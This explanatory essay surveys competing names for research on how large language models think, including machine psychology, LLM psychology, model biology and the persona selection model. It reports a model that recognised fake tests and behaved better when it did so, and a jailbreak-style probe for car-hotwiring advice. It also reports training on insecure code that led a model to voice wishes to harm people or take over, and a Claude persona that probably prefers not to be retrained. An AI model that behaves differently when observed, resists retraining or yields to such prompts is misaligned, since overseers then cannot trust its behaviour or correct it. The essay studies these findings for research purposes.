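# Competing names for the study of AI minds

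## The names and what a name can commit a researcher to

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to act as an assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Since 2022, researchers who study how LLMs think and behave have proposed several names for their work, including AI psychometrics, digital neuroscience, machine psychology, LLM psychology, model biology, AI psychiatry and model psychology. The work done under these names overlaps a good deal, and one researcher has worked under three of them. But every name borrows from an older science, and each of those sciences comes with views about what it studies and how.

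Researchers have something to study because nobody designed most of what a model does. Engineers choose the network's general layout and its training data. The network starts out as artificial neurons joined by connections of random strength, as Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, and training adjusts those strengths as the network repeatedly predicts the next word. The resulting strengths are the model's weights. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives an example from chess in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on the blog Cold Takes. Someone who looked in the code of the program AlphaZero to learn why it made a certain move would find mostly a vast set of connection strengths, rather than a rule about controlling the centre of the board. An LLM that turns out to do arithmetic or write verse poses the same problem.

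The two main stages of training are pre-training, which teaches the network to predict text, and post-training, which shapes the resulting predictor into an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a network learns to simulate many different characters during pre-training, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them. A character whose speech and conduct the network produces is called a persona. On this view, a person who chats with an assistant is dealing with something like a figure in a story that the network is writing. This hypothesis has some evidence behind it, but even if it is wrong, a researcher who writes that "the model is anxious" could mean either the character or the network that simulates it. TIME (2026) raised the same ambiguity about agency, asking whether agency, if these systems have any, belongs to the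 character or to the system that simulates it.

Researchers can study a model in two ways. In a behavioural study, they vary its input and record its output without looking inside. In an internal study, they read or alter its weights or its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a given text. Interpretability is the field that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. For instance, to find out how a model represents sycophancy, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared its activations when it was sycophantic with its activations when it was not. They could then inject the resulting pattern into the model and watch its behaviour change, as InfoQ (2025) reported.

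Studying only a model's behaviour can mislead researchers. In the interview *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey says his colleagues found activity inside an earlier Claude model that marked a scenario as a fake test. When they switched that activity off, the model misbehaved more, so anyone who had seen only its original behaviour would have judged it too favourably. However, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Psychology* that outsiders can run behavioural studies on commercial models whose internals the companies keep secret. They add that people ultimately care about behaviour, because that is what users encounter.

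In psychology, a construct is an unobserved property, such as anxiety or extraversion, that researchers infer from what they can observe. One way to measure a construct is self-report, which means asking people about themselves. The Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, has 44 statements that people rate from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) gave language models the same statements. A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. Neither property automatically carries over from people to models. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that a model's answers about its personality or morality depend heavily on how the researcher words the prompt. A score may therefore describe the model only under the prompt that was used.

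### When each name appeared

The dates below are when someone proposed each name in a title, an agenda or a job advertisement. Others may have used the same words earlier in passing. "Machine behaviour", the title of a 2019 article in *Nature* by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, came before the other names.

"AI psychometrics" is one of two names that go back to 2022. Max Pellert and four co-authors used it that year in the title of a preprint on PsyArXiv, a repository for psychology papers. The journal version appeared in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* in January 2024, with authors based at the University of Mannheim, the GESIS social science institute and other German and Austrian institutions. The name reverses an older phrase, "psychometric AI", which Pellert and colleagues say was used in the early 2000s for the attempt to build machines that could do well on tests of intelligence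 and mental ability. AI psychometrics is instead the study of the psychological profiles of machines that already exist.

In a post on Cold Takes, also from 2022, Karnofsky used "digital neuroscience" to mean reading the "digital brains" of AI systems to learn what they are aiming at, rather than inferring it from their behavior. This work barely existed at the time. Karnofsky listed it as one of three hopes for keeping advanced AI safe, but called it a young field whose problem might not be tractable.

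Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart proposed machine psychology in March 2023, as sole author of a preprint. The August 2024 version had seven co-authors, four of them at Google DeepMind, and was heavily revised. The early version took what Hagendorff called a behaviourist lens, which limited it to correlations between prompts and outputs. The later version still does not examine the models' inner workings, but it recommends experiments that test hypotheses about what underlies the behaviour.

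Feuillade--Montixi (2023) introduced the name "LLM psychology" in *Studying The Alien Mind*, posted on 5 December 2023 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe. The post belongs to a series, *Large Language Model Psychology*, which presents the subject as a new agenda for alignment research. Most of the work behind it took place at the third round of SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Feuillade--Montixi's profile now describes the approach as "Model Ethology" instead, after the branch of zoology that studies animal behaviour.

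Biological and medical names came into use in 2025. On 27 March, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a long study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) of the mechanisms inside one of its models. In July, Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that interpretability should "do model biology". In August, Field's article for the news site The Verge, *Anthropic studied what gives an AI system its 'personality'*, reported that Anthropic was hiring for an "AI psychiatry" team under Lindsey.

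By April 2026 Lindsey was leading what he called the "model psych team". He said in the interview that the abbreviation "stands for psychology or psychiatry or psychic. No one really knows what it means". His profile page at MATS, as the same training programme is now called, also uses "Model Psych".

The newer names have not replaced the older ones, and variants keep appearing. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) suggested "GPT-ology" for research on what LLMs can and cannot do. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, reviewed the testing literature under a narrower label than Pellert's. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, returned to Pellert's label and still called the field emerging. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) treats "machine psychology" and "AI psychology" as synonyms.

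### Subject, organism or instrument

The names reflect three ways of treating a model. One is to treat it as a subject, a participant whose responses are evidence of mental or mind-like properties. Hagendorff's first preprint openly describes LLMs as participants in psychology experiments. The definition includes "mind-like" because a researcher can look for reasoning strategies or biases in a model without holding a view on whether it feels anything.

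Treating a model as an organism means treating it as something grown by training, whose parts and functions researchers must discover. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) compares LLMs to a sourdough starter or a bonsai and admits that the comparison has become a trope among people who study their inner workings. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a more sober parallel between biology, which studies organisms, and interpretability, which studies artificial neural networks. Nanda told his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that there is still something to discover in an object people built because researchers know exactly what the network computes but not what the computations mean. Researchers can treat a model this way without assuming it has a mind, just as biologists can study yeast without assuming it has one.

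The third way is to treat the model as an instrument and check how well it works for a given use, without assuming that it has a mind. Suppose a clinic uses an LLM to score what patients write about their mental health. If rewording the prompt changes the scores, the clinic has a measurement problem, whatever the model is like inside. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* discusses such uses and notes that giving psychological tests to a model "does not require assuming that LLMs possess psychological traits in the human sense".

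A name suggests one of these treatments but doesn't commit a researcher to it. Pellert and colleagues give models a questionnaire written for human subjects and refer to the models' "personalities", but say in the same article that they "by no means aim to anthropomorphize" AI. Much of their argument would still hold if a reader treated the models as instruments throughout.

### Four kinds of commitment

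A name can commit a researcher on four points, one of which is the object of study. Feuillade--Montixi objects to studying an LLM as a coherent entity with a particular personality, since a clever prompt can make it produce almost any character, and thinks the text predictor underneath is the better place to start. Marks and colleagues think that people who deal with an assistant should reason about the Assistant persona in human terms. Both could say they study the psychology of a model, but they would be studying different things.

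A name can also commit a researcher to a view of what counts as evidence, whether that is a model's answers about itself, its behaviour under controlled conditions, or its activations. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra would add the history of its training. She told Quanta Magazine that the field should learn from evolutionary biology, because nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of the algorithm that trains the network.

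A name also implies what researchers may infer from their evidence. Hagendorff and colleagues borrow the logic of experimental psychology, in which a model should show behaviour Y if it has construct X, and behaviour Z if it doesn't. Seeing Y supports X only if the experimenter has used good controls to rule out other explanations. A model that fails to show Y on a given occasion may still have X, just as people who can do arithmetic sometimes get easy sums wrong. Karnofsky hoped researchers could infer more directly, from a model's internal representations, whether it believes what it says.

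Finally, a name can imply what researchers owe the thing they study. A human participant has a right to certain protections and a patient has a claim to care, while a hammer has neither. In the post, Feuillade--Montixi leaves open whether ethical concern should extend to AI systems, but notes that no ethical guidelines cover experiments on LLMs and that, because these experiments are so cheap to run, a mistake could mean suffering on an unprecedented scale.

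The table sets out the names on these points as their proposers or users present them.

| Name | Object of study | Evidence | What researchers may infer | What they owe the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychometrics (Pellert and colleagues) | An LLM that has absorbed traits, "metaphorically speaking", from human text | Answers to standard questionnaires | A profile of traits, values and biases that may affect outputs | Stated concern is for people whom biased outputs could harm |
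| Digital neuroscience (Cold Takes) | The network as a "digital brain" | Internal representations | What the system aims at, and whether it is deceiving anyone | Stated concern is for human safety |
| Machine psychology (Hagendorff and colleagues) | An LLM as a participant in experiments | Outputs under controlled changes of input | Constructs and strategies behind the behaviour | Stated duties concern sound method |
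| LLM psychology (Feuillade--Montixi) | An "alien mind" trained to predict text | Behaviour, in open exploration as well as experiments | Hidden variables that explain the behaviour | An open and serious question |
| Model biology (Lindsey and colleagues; Nanda) | Structure that emerged in training | Internal mechanisms | How the model produces a behaviour, and whether to worry about it | Stated concern is for human safety |
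| AI psychiatry (Field, on Anthropic's team) | A model's "personality" and its changes | Activations linked to character traits | What makes a model "evil" or sycophantic | The word suggests care for a patient; the reported aim is to explain bad conduct |
| Model psychology (MATS, on Lindsey's team) | Higher-level cognition, such as introspection and personas | Activations, read alongside behaviour | Signs of deception or of awareness of being tested | Stated aim is reliable models that fit human values |

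Researchers use the word "psychology" for both behavioural and internal study of models. Hagendorff and Feuillade--Montixi chose it to distinguish their work from research that examines a network's internals. Lindsey's team, part of Anthropic's interpretability group, does examine those internals, and he places its work on the border between cognitive neuroscience and psychology. A reader therefore cannot tell from the phrase "the psychology of a model" what kind of evidence to expect.

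The last column has little in it because most of the proposers write there about what they owe other people. "AI psychiatry" is the awkward case, because a psychiatrist ordinarily works for the good of the patient, while the research that Field reported aimed to learn what makes a model turn bad. The word has since been used in a second way. When Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos in April 2026, Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported that the company had given Claude 20 hours of psychiatry, this time with the model as the patient.

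## Machine psychology: the model as a participant in experiments

In machine psychology, the model takes the place of the human volunteer in a psychology experiment. A researcher gives it a short story, a puzzle or a game, records the answer, then changes one detail and repeats the test.

The proposers give mostly practical reasons for working this way. Section 1 gave two of them: users meet a model through its behaviour, and outsiders can test closed models. Behavioural methods also work on models of any size. Tracing the computations inside a network takes more work as the network grows, but an experimenter who needs only prompts and answers can give the same task to a small model and to one a thousand times larger. Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, point out that psychology developed its methods to study minds without direct access to the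 brain. They think these methods suit LLMs because the models are so large and their developers rarely disclose how they trained them.

Experiments can also show differences in how models reason that ordinary AI tests miss. A benchmark, the standard kind of test, scores a model by how many questions it gets right. Suppose two models each get 60 per cent of a set of logic problems right, but one makes its mistakes at random while the other goes wrong whenever a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion. Their scores are the same, but a psychologist would say they reason differently and could roughly predict where the second will fail next.

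Researchers in machine psychology can also look inside a model when that is possible. *The Personality Illusion*, which describes itself as machine psychology, recommends combining behavioural experiments with interpretability to link what a model does to the mechanisms that produce it.

### How the paper changed while its name stayed

Hagendorff's 2023 preprint proposed machine psychology as an "umbrella term" for many kinds of psychological test. It took a "behaviorist perspective" but accepted questionnaires as well as experiments. This combination is odd because behaviourism, which dominated American psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, gave little weight to what people reported about their own minds. The two are compatible only if researchers treat a model's answer to "I am easily upset" as one more output, with no special authority about the model. Much of the preprint's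 advice on method was about writing prompts.

Hagendorff rewrote the paper with a larger team because the idea had gained momentum, according to the University of Stuttgart's *New Publication* (2024). Two of the new co-authors, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with experiments from cognitive psychology.

In the 2024 version, Hagendorff and colleagues distrust self-report and want to infer constructs from controlled experiments. This is closer to cognitive psychology, which displaced behaviourism by arguing that psychologists could test claims about unobserved mental processes. A researcher who gave a model a personality questionnaire and published the scores would have been doing machine psychology by the standards of 2023, but would still need an experiment by those of 2024, because the meaning of the model's answers is doubtful.

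The same eight authors published "Machine Psychology for Language Models" in *Science Advances* in 2026, according to Hagendorff's page at the University of Stuttgart. The longer title is useful because "machine psychology" is also the name of a different programme, by Johansson and colleagues. The review *Attention heads of large language models* describes that programme, which builds on operant conditioning, the learning of behaviour from its consequences. Johansson's group hopes to use it to advance research on general AI, whereas Hagendorff's wants to find out what existing models do and why.

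### From a behaviour to a construct

As section 1 outlined, the 2024 paper tests for a construct X with a task on which a model with X should show behaviour Y and a model without X should show behaviour Z. X might be a strategy, such as judging how likely something is by how typical it seems, or an ability, such as keeping track of what another person believes. If models with and without X would be expected to give the same answer, the task can't show whether a model has X, even if the answer is impressive.

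If the model does Y, the researcher needs a control condition for each serious rival explanation, which keeps the rival cause but removes the reason X would give the model to do Y. If Y still appears, X was not needed to explain it.

Yax and Palminteri set out this kind of inference in Bayesian terms, as a way of updating probabilities on evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of X after seeing Y are

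odds of X after Y = odds of X before × P(Y if X) / P(Y if not X)

Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to have X or lack it. If a model with X would do Y 90 per cent of the time and a model without it 30 per cent of the time, seeing Y raises the probability of X from 50 to 75 per cent. But if the task appears in a textbook that the model read during training, a model without X might do Y 80 per cent of the time, and the same result would raise the probability only to about 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but real experiments go wrong in the same way. Good controls address this by making Y unlikely in a model without X.

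Failures are hard to interpret because competence, what someone is able to do, can exceed performance, what they do on a given occasion. With the first set of figures, seeing Z instead of Y lowers the probability of X from 50 to about 13 per cent. But if the instructions are so confusing that even a model with X would do Z half the time, seeing Z lowers it only to about 42 per cent. Andrew Lampinen, one of the Google DeepMind co-authors, had found such a case in earlier work on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Previous research had found language models less reliable than people on these sentences, but the people had received instructions and training, and the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt to prepare them, they did better than the people had.

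Yax and Palminteri apply the biologist's word "umwelt", the world as a particular animal perceives it, to models. An LLM receives text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words, so a model that miscounts the letters in a word may still be able to count. Converting a task designed for human eyes and hands into text can cause the same problem, and a researcher who overlooks it may report that a model lacks an ability it has.

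### The Linda problem, reworded

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised the Linda problem in the early 1980s. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people choose it because they judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller.

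Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the model the Linda problem, and it made the usual human error. This does not show that GPT-3 judged by resemblance, as people do, because the problem appears in many textbooks and web pages, and the model may have learned the answer from its training on a large part of the web. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on many written puzzles of this sort, but that small changes to the puzzles could cause it to make serious errors.

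Researchers call this contamination, meaning that the test, or something close to it, was in the training data. One safeguard is to write new items. For example, an item might describe Ruth, who is 34, spent her twenties crewing sailing boats and cleans beaches at weekends, and ask whether she is more likely to be an accountant or an accountant who belongs to an environmental group. A second new item keeps the description but changes the longer answer to "an accountant who lobbies for an oil company", which clashes with it. The table shows which answer to expect under each of four explanations.

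| What drives the model's answer | Original Linda problem | Ruth, fitting detail | Ruth, clashing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the description | Longer | Longer | Shorter |
| Memory of the published solution | Shorter | No prediction | No prediction |
| A bias towards longer answers | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| The rule of probability | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter |

Only resemblance predicts the first row. The original problem alone could not separate resemblance from a bias towards length, and a model that had memorized the answer could appear to understand probability.

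New names and occupations may not be enough to show that a model applies the rule. A model that has read hundreds of discussions of Linda could recognise the type of puzzle and have learned to choose the shorter answer, which would give the same results. The researcher can test for this by changing "and" to "or". "Ruth is an accountant or belongs to an environmental group" is at least as probable as "Ruth is an accountant", so the longer answer is now the right one. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made slight changes of wording that greatly changed the meaning, and found that the models' responses then diverged from people's. This happened even with Centaur, which its developers had trained specifically on responses from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues were arguing against using LLMs as substitutes for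 human participants, but their test works just as well in machine psychology, which studies the LLMs themselves.

A model may change its answer when a researcher alters something that should make no difference, such as the order of the options or the phrase that introduces the question. Researchers should therefore write many versions with the same meaning, shuffle the options and report results across all of them. Each version also needs several runs, because a model's output is usually partly random. Running one prompt a hundred times is no substitute for varying the prompt, since it shows only how the model responds to that prompt.

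Another control comes from research on people. Some people who choose the longer answer may read "accountant" as "accountant who does not belong to a group", which makes their choice more sensible. Changing the shorter option to "an accountant, whether or not she belongs to an environmental group" rules out that reading. If a model's error disappears with the new wording, the researcher has learned more about how the model interprets questions than about how it judges probability.

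### Eight models and their worldviews

Researchers have used the name for varied work. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) made GPT-3.5 a player in economic games and prompted it to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, which cites the *Science Advances* paper, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) treated eight models from six companies as a small population of subjects.

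Each model responded ten times to 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing (worth exploring) and alive (animate and intentional, rather than mechanical). The researchers sent every statement separately, so a model could not see its earlier answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, a comparison group of 5,171 adults averaged 3.35 for good, 2.88 for safe, 3.83 for enticing and 3.01 for alive. As a group, the models scored lower on all four, with the largest gap on alive. A second survey had 42 questions covering 119 positions on topics such as human nature and the source of morality, with the options shuffled each time. The models agreed on about half of the positions.

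Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to find out where the gloom comes from. The version with only pre-training scored within the human range on good, safe and alive, while the version with post-training scored significantly lower on all three. The comparison is well chosen because the second model was built from the first, but it covers only one pair and can't show which part of post-training is responsible. The human sample is also limited, because its members chose to take part and came mainly from the United States.

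The researchers then changed the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message, and measured safety as well as beliefs. They tested safety with 300 harmful requests about scientific subjects, and also checked how often the models refused harmless requests. A 171-word prompt based on contemplative ideas such as mindfulness and boundless care raised the belief scores for "safe" and "alive" by about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The models also gave more safe responses to harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Telling a model "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes" lowered its belief scores for "good" and "safe". This prompt also increased safe responses, but largely because the models refused more requests of all kinds.

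A third experiment shows why controls matter. Two copies of the same model talked freely, and four of the seven models tested this way drifted into what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state of profuse gratitude and mystical language. The models' safety improved more after conversations that ended this way than after others. But the blissful and ordinary conversations mostly came from different models, and with one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less successful. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore suspect that much of the effect comes simply from having a long, open-ended conversation.

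The study is a hybrid by the standards of the 2024 paper. It uses manipulations and repeated measurements, as an experiment does, but its data on beliefs are still questionnaire answers, whose validity is a problem for AI psychometrics.

### Whether mental terms add predictions

Lopez-Sola and colleagues write that models have "beliefs" about the world. Others would prefer to say that certain prompts make certain words more likely. Hagendorff and colleagues treat this as a choice between "thin" and "thick" descriptions. A thin description refers to a model's internal representations and computations, while a thick one uses psychological terms such as bias, strategy or belief.

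The argument for thick descriptions starts from their usefulness. A full list of the computations behind one answer would be accurate, but no one could read it, let alone use it to predict the next answer. Similarly, a neuroscientist could in principle describe Linda's vote as a pattern of firing neurons, but her friends would understand it better by asking what she believes. If a model's behaviour is complex enough, a psychological term may be the shortest accurate summary of it.

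The obvious danger is that researchers will apply psychological terms to models too readily. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (2026) observes that a system invites a metaphor from cognitive psychology when we meet it only through language and cannot see its billions of parameters. *Investigating Emergent Abilities and Their Normative Implications in Language Models*, the University of Stuttgart's description of Hagendorff's own project, lists the pitfalls of "rich psychological concepts" among the topics to investigate. Researchers can also borrow psychology's methods without its concepts. *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques* (2025) tested the model with made-up words, a standard tool in research on human language. The study assumed that the model's processes differ from ours and compared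 only how well the model and humans performed.

Using a mental term to explain a model's behavior ought to be justified. A reasonable test is whether the term predicts something new that could turn out false and that a plain description of the behavior would not have led anyone to expect. "The model chose the longer answer because it has the conjunction bias" fails this test, since the conjunction bias is just the name for choosing the longer answer. "The model judges by resemblance" passes, because it predicts that the error will disappear when the added detail clashes with the description in the question.

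Cognitive dissonance is a harder case. In people it is the discomfort of acting against one's attitudes, which they can relieve by changing the attitude. Researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then give its opinion of him. Its opinion moved toward the essay's position, and moved much further when the researchers gave it an apparent choice of which essay to write. The model's tendency to continue text consistently could explain the basic shift, since praise of Putin in the text makes more praise likely. But Steven Lehr, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) that this does not account for the effect of choice. Dissonance theory predicts that effect, because people who feel that they chose to write an essay usually change their minds more than people who had to write it.

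Predicting the effect of choice is a success for the term "dissonance", but another explanation predicts the same result. An essay is good evidence of what its writer thinks only if the writer chose to write it. A network that has learned how people write could therefore continue the text as someone who likes Putin, without any discomfort. Psychologists had a similar dispute about people in the 1960s and 1970s. In one experiment that favoured dissonance, participants who were given a pill and told it would make them tense changed their attitudes less, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. It is not clear what the equivalent of the pill would be for an LLM, and the theory's claim about discomfort remains untested in the model.

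Lopez-Sola and colleagues adopt a similar standard. For them, a model believes something "insofar as treating it as believing p helps explain and predict its behavior". Their results give the beliefs only modest support by this measure. The contemplative prompt made the models rate the world as safer and the tax-evasion prompt made them rate it as less safe, yet both increased safe responses. A defender could reply that the beliefs explain the difference in refusals, because a model that believes the world is dangerous will refuse harmless requests too. That explanation fits, but someone might also expect a prompt about a crime to produce more refusals without considering worldviews at all. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence linking worldviews to safety is correlational. They suggest finding a pattern in a model's activations that tracks one of these beliefs, then altering it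 to see whether the model's behaviour changes in other situations.

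## LLM psychology, model psychology and AI psychiatry: an unfamiliar mind or a character it plays

Most tests in machine psychology began as tests for people. Feuillade--Montixi, who proposed the name "LLM psychology" in 2023, thinks this is a poor place to start because an LLM is an "alien mind". On this view, a model has concepts and representations of the world and does more than repeat scraps of its training data, but it acquired them differently from any animal. Animals form abstractions from raw sensation, and humans then put some of those abstractions into words, whereas an LLM starts with the words. Feuillade--Montixi calls text prediction the model's "natural habitat" and wants researchers to consider how a passage of text was likely to continue before they decide what the continuation shows about the model.

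The primatologist Frans de Waal described how scientists once believed that humans were much better than other primates at recognising faces. They had mostly shown the other primates human faces, and primates are very good at recognising members of their own species. Feuillade--Montixi sees a similar mistake in an early Anthropic study, which asked a model whether it would make various statements and found that post-training had made it more inclined towards gun rights and Buddhism. A different prompt could have made the same model answer as a Methodist who wanted to ban guns.

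### Fieldwork and exact replay

Feuillade--Montixi draws on two traditions in the study of animals. Ivan Pavlov and B. F. Skinner put animals in controlled settings and recorded their responses to chosen stimuli. Jane Goodall lived among wild chimpanzees for years and discovered that they use tools. Experiments are better for testing a hypothesis, but they record only what the experimenter thought to measure. Fieldwork captures far more, though the observer's biases can affect what is recorded. It can also correct findings from controlled settings. The biologist L. David Mech, who had helped to spread the idea of the "alpha wolf", later found that the dominance hierarchies of captive wolves were absent in the wild.

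Fieldwork on an LLM means long, fairly unplanned exploration of what the model does in different contexts. Feuillade--Montixi thinks AI researchers undervalue it, partly because they have good reason to fear reading too much into a model's behaviour. But it is unusually easy to follow an observation of a model with an experiment. The researcher can save all the text that led up to a surprising reply, change one phrase and run the model again. Goodall could not repeat an afternoon in the forest with one detail changed, and a chimpanzee that goes through the same trial twice may remember the first.

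Suppose a researcher wants to know when a chat model will explain how to hotwire a car, despite being trained to refuse. The researcher tries prompts until one works, perhaps a message from a panicked driver stranded somewhere remote, then changes the setting to a city, makes the message calmer, or cuts it by half. Feuillade--Montixi reports that realistic emergencies and longer prompts tended to work better, and that some kinds of illegal advice were easier to obtain than others. These patterns suggest further changes to try. Researchers who can train models can also compare copies saved at different stages of training, or leave certain examples out of the training data.

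The replay is exact only if the researcher controls the model's version and the settings that govern its random choices. A company that offers a model over the internet can change its weights without telling anyone. A researcher who branches one conversation into fifty slightly different versions will also probably find a few changes that seem to matter by chance, so any pattern needs a fresh test on conversations that weren't used to find it. A commenter on the series similarly asked for controlled measurements rather than examples, and for predictions about what models will be able to do, written down before anyone tests them. The commenter wanted model psychology to be less like Freud's interpretations of his patients and more like cognitive behavioural therapy, which makes claims that researchers can check with numbers.

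### A wrong sum in Python

The series first called its subject "model psychology" and defined it as the study of how LLMs simulate the behaviour of "agentic entities", meaning characters that act on their aims. One commenter disliked this definition and took "model psych" to mean studying any model as a black box, through its inputs and outputs alone. That would include models other than LLMs, and questions where characters don't matter, such as when a model makes mistakes and what those mistakes reveal about how it predicts text.

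The commenter illustrated this with a record of a session in the programming language Python, in which Python generates two random numbers, roughly 0.98 and 0.75, and the user asks for their sum. An LLM given this record has to predict the next line. The commenter asked whether, if the LLM produces the wrong number, the simulated Python has made a mistake. It would be odd to say so, since Python is not a character who might be careless and the real program would have added the numbers correctly. It seems much more natural to attribute the error to the network.

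The commenter thought this error was a good subject for model psychology. Feuillade--Montixi found such errors interesting but left them out, arguing that a psychologist's time is best spent on the behaviour of agent-like characters and the abilities they can draw on. Feuillade--Montixi later changed the name to "LLM psychology" because "model psychology" was too vague. The new name resolves the complaint about other kinds of model but not the problem raised by the Python session, since anyone who hears "LLM psychology" would reasonably expect it to include how an LLM does sums.

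Feuillade--Montixi's reply offers a way to tell the two kinds of error apart. When a user asks ChatGPT for a sum, the character ChatGPT answers, so a wrong answer could come from the character or from the network. A researcher who wants to know what the network can do should ask many characters the same question. Feuillade--Montixi expected the characters to have mostly the same ability at arithmetic, but thought that changing the character could make a large difference in biology or cooking. If a model can explain how to fix a split hollandaise when it plays a chef but not when it plays a bored teenager, the network has the knowledge, and the failure is part of an accurate portrayal of the teenager.

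Another commenter objected to calling the network itself a "mind" and compared it to a stage that automatically produces lifelike mechanical actors to suit each text. In this comparison, only the actors have goals. The commenter argued that the same kind of network, trained on astronomical data, would simulate planets and stars well without wanting anything. The commenter was not surprised that psychologists find human traits in the actors, since the actors are copies of humans, and was more interested in where the copy fails.

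Feuillade-Montixi replied that people also behave differently with their families and in front of an audience, and we still credit each of them with one mind. Nobody could yet tell, at least for chat models, whether there were only actors on a stage or also a puppeteer behind them. Feuillade-Montixi conceded that "mind" might be confusing and decided to use "cognition" for the time being. The other reader agreed that "puppeteer" was a fair word for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well and can teach it to flatter users even if nobody put flattery in the training examples.

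### The case for a character

The persona selection model, introduced in section 1, mostly treats an AI assistant as a character the network plays, the Assistant, rather than as an unfamiliar mind. Marks and colleagues trace the idea through several earlier writers. Their contribution is to name it, collect the evidence and work out what would follow if it were true. In a shorter version for general readers, Anthropic leaves open whether the AI system is human-like "in its own right", but says it makes sense to discuss the psychology of its personas, as one would with characters in a novel.

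The best evidence comes from cases where training in one area changes a model's behavior in others. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States had 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would give this answer to this request. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, and someone who uses the old bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Training a model on such answers makes the Assistant more like the person who would give them.

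Bayes' theorem, which section 2 applied to experiments, shows how this could work. Suppose a network starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer hides a flaw in half of all programs, and a decent one leaves such a flaw in one of a hundred. A single flawed program then multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability of malice from 1 per cent to about 34. If the user had asked for insecure code, say for a class on computer security, both programmers would supply it nearly every time, so the odds should hardly change. These numbers are invented, but when researchers added an explicit request for insecure code to the training examples, the model did not become broadly malicious. The code was the same with and without the request, so it is hard to explain the malice by the code alone.

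Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that would be strange in anything except a character. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which mentioned a secret goal, and the model continued it by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in them, so the network probably took the goal from the stories.

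Some of the evidence comes from activations inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, where researchers found a pattern they could strengthen or weaken to increase or reduce the malicious behaviour that followed harmful training. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary pre-training documents. The harmful training therefore seems to have drawn on a representation of such characters that the model had learned in pre-training. Marks and colleagues admit that current methods may be better at finding patterns from pre-training than patterns created by post-training, which would make their case look stronger than it is.

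### Reasoning about the Assistant as if it were a person

If this account is right, reasoning about an assistant as if it were human has two uses. One is to predict what it will do. Marks and colleagues reason that if Claude, the character, prefers not to answer harmful requests, it will probably also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. A person with the first preference would usually have the second. The term "prefer" therefore passes the test that section 2 set for mental terms.

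The other use is to predict what training will do to the character. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. Developers face a similar choice when they want a model to keep its system prompt confidential. They could train it to claim that it doesn't know of any such prompt, or to reply that it can't disclose the prompt. Both answers keep the prompt confidential, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues expect that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. They have a similar worry about training a model to deny that it has emotions, because the network might learn to represent the Assistant as having emotions and hiding them.

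This is advice about raising a character, and it explains why people with no interest in machine consciousness might want to use psychological language. Feuillade--Montixi's warning about implicit anthropomorphism still holds, because human terms that fit the character may be wrong for the network that produces it.

### How much the character explains

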